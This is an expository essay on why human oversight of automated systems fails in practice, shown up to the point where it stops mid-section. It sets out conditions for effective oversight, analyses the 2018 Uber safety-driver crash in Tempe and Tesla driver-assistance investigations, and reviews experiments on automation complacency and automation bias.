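# Human oversight that existed on paper and failed in operation

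## What human oversight needs in order to work

Human oversight means that a person or body has the task of watching, reviewing or approving what an automated system does, and of stopping or changing it. On 18 March 2018, a test car running on Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat had this task, but she was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2019) calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond.

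Lawmakers rely a good deal on human overseers. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reports that Green analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found calls to limit fully automated decisions and an emphasis on human discretion. The EU's AI Act goes further for the systems it classes as high-risk. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 14 requires that a human be able to override them. For the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and public benefits, this duty now starts only on 2 December 2027.

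Duties like this one produce oversight on paper, meaning oversight that exists according to a law, certificate, contract or company policy, whether or not it works. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

Definitions of oversight differ on how much power it requires. Sterz and colleagues count any supervision of a system by at least one person, "typically" with authority to influence it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, makes the ability to intervene part of its definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The looser definition is better for studying failures. Requiring real power would exclude reviewers whose managers forbid them to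 disagree, and so leave out some of the worst failures.

Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system too little, typically because it rarely fails, as when a driver stops watching the road. Automation bias is following a system's advice when other available information shows that the advice is wrong, as when a doctor can see that a scan is clean but still signs the software's diagnosis. Researchers had mostly treated the two separately before Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the studies of both and proposed a single model based on attention. They found that complacency sets in when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

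Both problems can arise without laziness. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational for people to turn to other work when a system is reliable, and that they then become careless after a long run without bad consequences. The NTSB concluded that the better the automation, the more likely the operator is to miss its failure.

### Approving, monitoring and certifying

A person can oversee a system at three points, and doing nothing has a different effect at each. If an official must approve every decision, such as a benefit refusal drafted by software, the refusal does not go out without a signature. If someone monitors a running system, as a safety driver or control-room operator does, the system carries on until somebody intervenes. If someone certifies a system before it goes into use, the certificate covers every later copy and all later use until somebody withdraws it.

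The defaults affect how oversight fails. An approver has specific cases to decide, and the usual problem is that there are too many. A monitor may go for weeks with nothing to do, so attention tends to be the first thing to fail. A certifier has months to work and no emergency, but gets most of the information about the product from the company that wants the certificate.

The EDPS regards real-time oversight as the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. That seems right for a single decision, but if a certifier approves a faulty design, every operator who uses it faces the same fault. The certifier had months to find the fault, while many of the operators will have only seconds to respond to it.

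Gaube and colleagues divide oversight differently. Their real-time layer covers both approval and monitoring, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report. Above it are a systemic layer, where designers track performance over many cases and redesign or retrain the system, and a compliance layer, where officers enforce regulations and contracts. The systemic layer matters because some faults, such as unequal treatment of a group, show up only in aggregate, and a conscientious reviewer of individual files could miss them for years.

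In practice, the forms of oversight can be hard to tell apart. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, each with its own level of support. Advisers had the authority to override the result, that is, to depart from what the system recommended. Although this arrangement resembles approval, the adviser's job is closer to monitoring if the category stands unless the adviser acts against it.

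### Six conditions

Oversight in any of these forms can prevent harm only if the overseer pays attention to the system, has the time and information to judge it, is free to decide against it, is independent of the party being overseen, and can get a warning to someone who can act.

Overseers lose attention most easily when the work is dull. Sterz and colleagues imagine a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles in a job so uneventful that a normal mind is bound to wander, and they conclude that such oversight is ineffective. Overseers also need enough time, and how much depends on the judgement involved. The EDPS contrasts a reviewer who confirms that a photograph shows a person driving with one who must decide whether the driver is committing an infraction. A quota that suits the first reviewer will give the second too little time.

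Overseers need to know what the system is doing, what interventions are available and what each would bring about. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 requires an understanding of the output but never mentions the input, although a reviewer who cannot see the input is unlikely to notice that the data were wrong. Overseers also need training. Courts in the Basque Country use a scoring tool called EPV-R to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret it, so in some instances they followed the score without examining it.

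Training cannot fully meet this condition. In a 1983 paper that the EDPS quotes at length, Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. Nobody can check in real time how the computer applies its rules, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

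Working conditions and managers can limit an overseer's freedom to decide otherwise. The Polish advisers had the authority to override the system, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines on when to use it. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence a system, such as a broken stop button. A review is nominal if it takes place but cannot, or in practice does not, change the outcome.

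Paperwork can discourage overrides as much as a ban would. A reviewer who must file a report after every override, and expects to struggle to explain it, may let a wrong output stand. Yet auditors need a record of overrides, and the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends logging and analysing all of them. Asking reviewers for reasons when they agree with the system as well as when they disagree would partly even out the work, but it would take more time.

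Independence concerns what the overseer stands to gain or lose. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfairness in the software that ranks them. These duties conflict when fairness means inviting someone the software ranked lower. In a study of 1,400 professionals by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which the EDPS summarises, employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

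Unlike a driver who can brake, an adviser or inspector depends on someone else to act on an objection. Even an attentive, informed and independent adviser achieves nothing if the objection never reaches a person with the power to act. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual standardised school grades with an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

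The list of six is a way to sort cases and has no authority of its own. It most closely resembles the account by Sterz and colleagues, which holds that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power (the ability to make a relevant difference), epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control (the ability to choose an action and carry it through) and fitting intentions (the will to reduce the risk). The table compares the two lists and gives a practical measure from the EDPS's checklist for each condition.

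| Condition | Nearest condition in Sterz and colleagues | A matching measure in the EDPS checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Self-control | Simulated anomalies at regular intervals; rotation between tasks |
| Time | Epistemic access; in extreme cases causal power | A maximum workload for each shift |
| Information | Epistemic access | Plain-language reasons for each decision; confidence scores |
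| Freedom to decide otherwise | Causal power; self-control | Authority to halt the system without reprisal |
| Independence | Fitting intentions | Audit by an independent third party |
| A route for warnings | Causal power | A formal escalation procedure, up to senior management |

The finer division has some advantages. The four conditions describe a person, while independence and a route for warnings describe the organisation around that person, where an investigator can look for documents. Attention should also be listed separately. When the EDPS restated the four conditions, it replaced self-control with "agency", the ability to override, and its list no longer covered lapses of attention. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) still includes them.

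The six conditions also leave out the reviewer's intentions. A reviewer could satisfy all six and still act from malice, like the racist admissions officer in Sterz and colleagues' example, who overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Requiring fitting intentions would exclude that officer, but requiring independence does not.

Neither list specifies how much of each condition is enough. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and defend vague words like "sufficient" because a factory robot and a university admissions tool have different requirements. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer and less severe. Results are the better test in principle, but they arrive late, and an organisation can check conditions before anyone is hurt.

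### A worked example

Suppose that a system makes an error, and that each of the six conditions holds with probability 0.9, given that the earlier ones hold. All six then hold with probability 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, so the overseer catches about 53% of errors. If the probability for one condition falls to 0.1 while the others stay at 0.9, the overseer catches about 6% (0.1 × 0.9⁵). These numbers are hypothetical, but they illustrate how a chain of individually good safeguards can perform badly.

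If 100 of 10,000 decisions are wrong and each of the six conditions holds 90% of the time, 47 of the wrong decisions get through. If one condition holds only 10% of the time, with the other five still at 90%, 94 get through. Raising those five to 100% would hardly help, because the overseer would still catch only one error in ten. To catch nine in ten, an organisation would need each condition to hold about 98% of the time.

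The EDPS recommends a second reviewer for high-stakes decisions. How much this helps depends on whether the two reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If each has a 53% chance of catching an error and they fail independently, together they catch about 78%. But if both rely on the same file, and it contains the relevant fact only one time in ten, together they catch about 8%, compared with about 5% for one reviewer alone.

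The model is crude because real conditions can be only partly met, and they affect one another. A reviewer short of time, for example, is usually short of information too. The model also leaves out the harm reviewers cause when they override correct outputs, which Sterz and colleagues note that people do when they trust a system too little or themselves too much. The EDPS sensibly advises that a system needing frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until its makers have dealt with the risks.

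### What case evidence can and cannot show

An accident report is written only after an error gets through, so an overseer who catches 99% of errors looks the same in it as one who catches 53%. Organisations seldom record the errors that overseers catch.

Human error has played a part in up to 80% of aviation accidents, according to figures collected by NASA researchers Holbrook and Null. People have used that figure to argue for reducing the role of pilots or removing them. But observers on ordinary flights found that pilots step in to manage a malfunction on 20% of them. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) argue in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* that without data on routine success, people make safety and design decisions from a small and unrepresentative sample.

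*The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), by the pilots' union ALPA, estimates how many times pilots intervene for each accident to which human error contributes. Worldwide jet data for 2007 to 2016 show about 629,000 successful flights per accident. If pilots intervene on 20 per cent of flights, that is roughly 126,000 interventions per accident. If human error contributes to 80 per cent of accidents, there are more than 157,000 interventions for each of those accidents. The union has an interest in a high number, and many of the malfunctions would presumably have ended harmlessly without intervention. Still, if only one intervention in a thousand averted an accident, pilots would have averted 157 accidents for each one they contributed to.

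A set of failures can show how a condition for effective oversight breaks down, sometimes in great detail, but it cannot show how often oversight fails. It also cannot prove on its own that the broken condition caused the harm. To establish that, an investigator would want to know how often the same condition was broken on days when no harm occurred.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was, also distorts the evidence. *Postdiction* connects it to the gap between accusers and accused after medical errors and nuclear accidents. In an experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants on average put the probability of the actual outcome at about 61% under hindsight instructions and about 50% under foresight instructions. Those who began with hindsight instructions lowered their estimates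 to about 49% when switched to foresight instructions, so people can apparently correct for the bias when asked.

A related bias affects how people judge decision makers. Subjects in Baron and Hershey (1988) rated the thinking behind a decision as better, and the decision maker as more competent, when the outcome was good, even though they knew they had all the information the decision maker had. Those who were asked thought that outcomes should not count. An official who ignores a vague warning will rarely face the same questions when nothing goes wrong as when something does.

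Hindsight bias doesn't affect all judgments in the same way. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants who learned the outcome of an event rated it as less foreseeable than before, but their memory of what they had expected moved closer to what had happened. The memory shift is more troubling for inquiries, because much testimony consists of people recalling what they expected. Memos, emails and logs dated before the harm avoid this problem, but investigators who search them for warnings will usually find some, and seldom count the similar warnings that weren't followed by harm.

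## The safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe carried an operator because the software was still in development and Uber relied on a person to step in when it failed. Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had installed its own automated driving system on the car, a Volvo XC90. On pre-mapped routes the system did all the driving, including lane changes and stops at traffic lights. Uber's procedures required the operator to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake pedal, and take over in an emergency.

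On the evening of the crash, the car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across the northbound lanes of North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and lit by street lights. Investigators found that nothing would have blocked the operator's view of her from the moment the car's sensors detected her.

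### The last six seconds

The system combined readings from radar, cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It classed each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and used the class to predict where the object would go. For instance, it generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would keep travelling along that lane. It also used the object's earlier positions, but discarded them each time the class changed. It treated anything classed as "other" as stationary.

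The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg, so it kept losing track of her movement. A few seconds of continuous tracking would have shown something moving steadily across the road. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's logs and cabin video.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 44 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
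| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects her; class: vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Class: other; predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Class: vehicle; predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Class: vehicle; predicted to travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Class switches several times between vehicle and other | Looking down |
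| 2.6 | 44.6 | Class: bicycle; predicted to stay still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Class: bicycle; predicted to travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Class: other; partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Class: bicycle; fully in the car's path; recognises an emergency and suppresses braking | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
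| 0.2 | 40.5 | Suppression ends; begins a gradual slowdown and sounds an alert | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Disengages when the operator takes the wheel | Steers left |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | Off | Brakes |

The system never classed Herzberg as a pedestrian, and it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber knew that people did this. Its training course for operators used motorised dummies as jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones.

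The one-second delay that began 1.2 seconds before impact was deliberate. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, or until the operator took control. Uber said it added this "action suppression" because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

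When the system's one-second delay before emergency braking ended, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it slowed the car gently and sounded an alert, even if braking harder would have made the impact less severe. The collision with Herzberg was unavoidable by then, so the operator heard the alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

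The limit on how quickly braking could build up may have mattered as much as the delay. Under that limit, 5 metres per second cubed, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its full permitted braking, but the system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Even without the delay, the car would have slowed by only about 8 mph.

To judge whether an attentive operator would have done better, the NTSB calculated the time available to react from two starting points. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the car was then finishing a curve, where drivers seldom look beyond their own lane. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the car had reached the straight, about 243 feet from the point of impact, and an attentive driver would normally have been scanning the area where she was. Police tests showed that the car could stop from 44 mph in about 2.1 seconds, so the operator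 would have had to brake within 3.5 seconds of the detection, or within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight. The agency based its estimate of two to four seconds on these figures.

The estimate looks cautious. It matches the time to impact at full speed minus the stopping time, but a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover in the same time at a steady speed. Full braking about a second later might therefore still have stopped the car in time, although brakes take a moment to reach full force and few drivers immediately press them as hard as they can. Herzberg becomes visible in the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see considerably more than the camera recorded.

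### Safeguards that Uber had removed

Besides the operator, the Volvo had a factory-installed safety system, City Safety, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver and brake automatically. Uber and Volvo had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. They gave two technical reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module could not prioritize between the systems if both sent commands.

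Volvo later simulated the crash with City Safety on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of the variations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. City Safety was also meant to handle pedestrians at car speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster for most of the approach. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the conditions on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

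In the simulation, City Safety began braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognised the emergency. Most of the difference in outcome therefore seems to have come from braking hard at once, which Uber's rules did not allow, rather than from earlier detection.

Uber had also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one operator sat behind the wheel while an "event tagger" sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and made notes on anything unusual. Uber merged the two jobs in September and October 2017, after fitting a tablet that made tagging simpler. It told investigators that the change was an operational decision that let it put more test cars on the road. The operator in the crash had begun her training as a tagger and switched to the single-operator role on 25 October.

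A second operator could have seen Herzberg and would have reminded the driver of her duties. The NTSB added that removing the second operator gave the remaining one more to do, since she now occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, thought Uber's managers were complacent too. In a statement attached to the report, he wrote that the company had decided it did not need a dedicated observer because everything was going so well.

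By March 2018 the factory braking was off, the replacement system could not brake hard in this situation, and the passenger seat was empty. Each decision made some sense by itself, but each relied on the operator to make up for the lost protection. Uber had no safety department or dedicated safety manager to assess the combined effect. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also responsible for safety.

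### The phone ban and the cameras

Uber's written rules banned phone use at the wheel and classed it as a critical offence punishable by dismissal. A camera filmed the operator throughout each trip, and Uber encouraged operators to report their own violations and those of colleagues.

In practice, supervisors rarely watched the video. Uber said managers made random spot checks but could not document how many. It acknowledged that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers reviewing video found 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine of them and gave the other nine remedial training, although its policy called for dismissal.

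The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had examined this operator's video before the crash. No colleague had reported her, and Uber had given her an award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative in the last quarter of 2017. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

Phone records showed that the safety driver's account was streaming a television show throughout the crash trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the impact, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent nearly 11 of 31.5 minutes (34%) looking down at the bottom of the console. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, on the section of road where the crash happened one lap later. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

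Uber could have discovered with very little work that its safety driver was often looking down. Twenty random stills from that trip would, on average, have shown her doing so in about seven. Uber had 16 supervisors for 254 operators in Tempe, or roughly one for every 16, and checking a few stills per operator each week would have taken each supervisor an hour or two at most. Nobody can know how she behaved on earlier trips, but Uber seldom looked at its recordings, so it could not tell which operators were careful and which watched television.

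Dropping the tagger also weakened the reporting system. The tagger, in the next seat, was best placed to notice an operator using a phone, and after October 2017 operators usually worked alone. Uber didn't always follow its other rules either. Its policy required a drug test after a crash, but nobody asked the operator to take one, even though her supervisor came to the scene. A police specialist saw no sign of impairment, and the NTSB ruled it out as a factor, so the missed test had no bearing on the cause. But it suggests that the neglect of the video was part of a wider habit.

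### What Arizona required

Uber did not need Arizona's approval to test there. A 2015 executive order let companies test automated vehicles on public roads as long as someone, inside or outside the vehicle, could direct its movement if necessary. The state did not ask for an application, a safety plan or an explanation of how the company would keep its operators attentive.

The governor issued a new order on 1 March 2018, less than three weeks before the crash. It required companies testing cars with nobody inside to state in writing that the cars met certain conditions, such as being able to reach a low-risk state after a failure. The state's transport department had no process for checking these statements. Companies with a person in the car only had to follow existing traffic laws and regulations. Uber submitted nothing because it always had an operator on board, which made it exempt.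 No official asked whether the operator was able to oversee the car.

Other states asked for more. California required a permit, specialised operator training and prior testing in controlled conditions. Pennsylvania had no guidance when Uber was testing there before the crash. It published some in July 2018, and officials said the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it. For tests above 25 mph, Pennsylvania asked for either a second operator in the front or enhanced training for a single operator, though applying for a permit remained voluntary. The NTSB praised both states' approach but noted that no comprehensive study had measured whether such rules made testing safer.

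Federal oversight was voluntary as well. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards, invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but published no evaluations of them. By late 2019, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but at the time of the report, 20 months later, other developers could still test there as Uber had.

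### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. Testing resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop near the company's Pittsburgh headquarters and at no more than 25 mph. Every car again carried two operators, now called mission specialists. The one in the driver's seat only watched the road and took over when necessary, while the other did the tagging and helped watch the road.

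After the crash, Uber introduced a camera system that detected when the person in the driver's seat had looked away from the road for several seconds. It immediately sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who watched the clip. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and required a break after two. Employees had to separately acknowledge the phone policy, which had previously been part of a booklet. Any employee could raise a safety concern and ask for testing to stop.

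Uber's technical changes after the crash quickly undid its earlier compromises. Uber moved its radar to a different frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command would take priority, so that City Safety could stay on during automated driving. The software stopped discarding an object's track when its class changed, and it could now predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second delay, quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up, and let the car brake hard even when this could only reduce the force of an impact. Uber reported that false alarms had not increased at 25 mph.

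Uber also replayed the crash in simulation with its software from September 2018. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 290 feet and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, which avoided the collision. Uber ran this test itself, and developers can adjust software to suit a crash they have already studied. Still, the problems that had justified switching off Volvo's brakes were real but took Uber only six to nine months to solve, and it could have solved them before it put the cars on public roads.

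### Whose failure was it?

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, supervising operators ineffectively and lacking measures against automation complacency. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood.

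In *Death By Uber 4*, Green accepts almost all of this analysis but rejects the conclusion. He starts from the agency's own point that people are very poor at watching a reliable system for rare failures. Uber gave the operator exactly that task and had her repeat it on the same road dozens of times, so lapses of attention were to be expected. Green argues that responsibility for the cause should go to whoever had the most time and knowledge to prevent the death. Uber had ample time and resources to design its tests, while the operator had a few seconds. He also reports that an Uber engineer raised concerns a few days before the crash and that the company took no action.

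Green suspects that the agency was following an old convention in transport safety of calling the event closest to the crash its probable cause and listing earlier events as contributing factors. He sees the same convention in the often-repeated claim that human error causes 94% of road crashes. NHTSA, which produced the figure, noted that it means only that the driver had the last chance to avoid the crash, and that readers should not take it as a finding of cause or fault.

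The main problem with Green's view is that the operator did more than let her mind wander. About 15 minutes before the drive began, she took out her phone and put it at the bottom of the console, though she knew phone use was forbidden in the car. Monotony explains drifting attention better than it explains watching a television show. The NTSB described her longest look away as a clear example of deliberate distraction, but it also called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Green answers that the important question is why she felt safe looking away, whatever she was looking at. He notes that she said she was using Slack, a messaging app, for work. If true, this would matter a good deal to how much blame she deserves, but a driver reading work messages would also have missed Herzberg.

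His argument has some support. Uber seldom checked its video but still found 18 other operators breaking the same rule, which suggests that the problem lay at least partly in the job. The figure doesn't measure how common phone use was, because managers usually looked at the video only after a report. Many operators may have obeyed the rule on every trip.

Green also concludes that some normal drivers would have hit Herzberg even while watching the road, and that prosecutors should therefore not have charged the operator. This is the weaker part of his case, because the operator did not need to stop the car to avoid hitting Herzberg. In most of Volvo's simulations, slowing down gave Herzberg enough time to get out of the way. Still, two seconds is not long for someone supervising a car to see a pedestrian in dark clothing, realise that the car will not react, and brake.

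With a different operator, Herzberg might well have lived that night, but Uber would still have been sending lone operators around the same loop with nobody checking on them, and another might eventually have looked away at the wrong moment. The simulation suggests that Herzberg would probably have survived if Volvo's braking had been switched on, even with the same operator not watching the road. Uber's decisions are therefore the more useful ones to correct, whatever the operator deserved. The NTSB likewise addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations: two to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber.

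### Supervising partly automated cars in 2026

Uber's operators had at least three weeks of training, written procedures and a supervisor. Most people who now supervise automated driving are ordinary car owners with none of these. Their cars have Level 2 automation, which means the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over. Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD) are the best-known examples.

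The day after the NTSB adopted its report on the Tempe crash, its chairman told the US Senate that partially automated cars, such as Teslas with Autopilot, deserved equal and more immediate concern. Since 2016 the agency had investigated four crashes in which Autopilot was engaged, three of them fatal (Sumwalt, 2019, *Highly Automated Vehicles*). Tesla told owners that Autopilot was for highways with a central divider and no cross traffic, but the software let them use it on any road with adequate lane markings. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road in Williston, Florida, and in 2019 a very similar fatal crash happened in Delray Beach.

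After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked carmakers to restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Five manufacturers described steps they were taking. Tesla replied that such limits did not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. NHTSA said it had no plans to check whether manufacturers built in the restrictions, but would act if it found a defect. Sumwalt called this position misguided.

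The agency also asked six manufacturers for better ways to sense whether a driver was paying attention. Tesla's cars had judged this mainly by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. The Williston investigators considered that a poor measure, since a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road. Tesla later added a cabin camera to monitor the driver, which comes closer to what Uber installed after Tempe. But Uber's system also sent reports to a supervisor who could take a driver off the road, while a private owner gets the alert and has no supervisor.

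In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after NHTSA found that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla issued a software update that made the alerts more prominent. In April 2024, after further crashes in cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate.

A jury can divide responsibility between parties, unlike a finding of a single probable cause. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned about two-thirds of the blame for a fatal 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, to the driver and one-third to Tesla. The driver was using Autopilot and had reached for a dropped phone while his foot was on the accelerator. The verdict applies only to that crash and does not establish how well Tesla's monitoring works in general.

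*Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that Tesla has consistently argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers the system cannot drive by itself and that they must always be ready to intervene. NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD in October 2025, covering 2.9 million cars, after reports of cars running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. By December it was looking at 62 complaints. Many of the drivers in the accidents said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically.

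In October 2024, after a Tesla using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into how FSD performs in poor visibility. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, the regulator has since widened it to more than 3.2 million cars. FSD relies on cameras alone, and another function is meant to warn the driver when fog, glare or dust impairs the cameras. NHTSA found evidence that this function can fail to detect the problem, and that in some crashes drivers did not get a warning in time. In other incidents, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Better monitoring of the driver's eyes would do little to help, because a driver who can see the fog still cannot see that the software has lost the car in front.

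NHTSA upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis, which means it has enough information to suggest that a safety problem may be real and significant, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. The analysis covers nine crashes, but without the number of miles driven in similar conditions, that count can't show whether FSD is more or less dangerous than an unassisted driver.

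Driver attention also remains a problem. *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a Democratic member of the House of Representatives urged NHTSA in September 2026 to act on misuse of Autopilot and FSD, including by drivers who fall asleep. If a driver can sleep while the car keeps going, its attention checks have failed, at least for a while, but such cases do not show how often the checks succeed.

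Outsiders have little evidence for judging driver oversight in Tesla crashes. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the visibility investigation were either fully redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction. In October 2026 Lambert, in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median and killed*, reported that Tesla's data showed driver assistance was engaged when one of its cars crossed a median and killed Phillip Eastman, but the published record was redacted. A month later Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found redacted federal filings on three more fatal crashes with driver assistance engaged. A reader who knows only that the system was engaged cannot tell whether the driver was watching the road, whether the car had warned them, or how long they had to respond. The NTSB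 could answer all three questions about Tempe because Uber gave it the logs and the cabin video.

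## Experiments on people who supervise machines

NTSB investigators could show when the operator in Tempe looked away, but they could not tell from one crash how many other people would have done the same. Experimenters can give many people the same machine to supervise, decide when it will fail and count how many notice.

### Watching for rare failures

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force needed to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before he began to miss them. Norman Mackworth, a Cambridge psychologist, studied this using a clock with a blank face and one pointer. The pointer moved one step every second but occasionally jumped two, and volunteers had to press a key whenever they saw a double jump. In two-hour sessions, they missed roughly one double jump in six during the first half hour and one in four during each later half hour. The jumps did not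 get harder to see, so the volunteers' attention must have declined.

Mackworth's volunteers did all the watching themselves, whereas Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave people a machine that did most of it. In two experiments, 40 participants flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

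After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than participants whose routine changed in reliability. A likely explanation is that the changes kept reminding people that the routine could fail. People who oversee software that performs at the same level for months get no such reminder.

When participants only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. Mackworth's volunteers also had only one task and still got worse at it, but their sessions were four times as long. The comparison suggests that a second job can impair an overseer's monitoring by more than the time it takes up, which counts against Uber's decision to give the driver the tagger's work.

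Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review also found that complacency and automation bias affected experts as well as novices. Practice did not remove complacency. Training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output did not prevent automation bias, and neither did working in a team.

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses. The experiments give little reason to think that awareness will be enough.

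### Following wrong advice

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator to track a target and respond to gauge readings. Some also had an automated aid that announced events needing a response. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was not. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those without an aid. Psychologists call these errors of omission. They call it an error of commission when someone follows a wrong instruction from an aid, which the students did about 65% of the time even though the gauges contradicted it.

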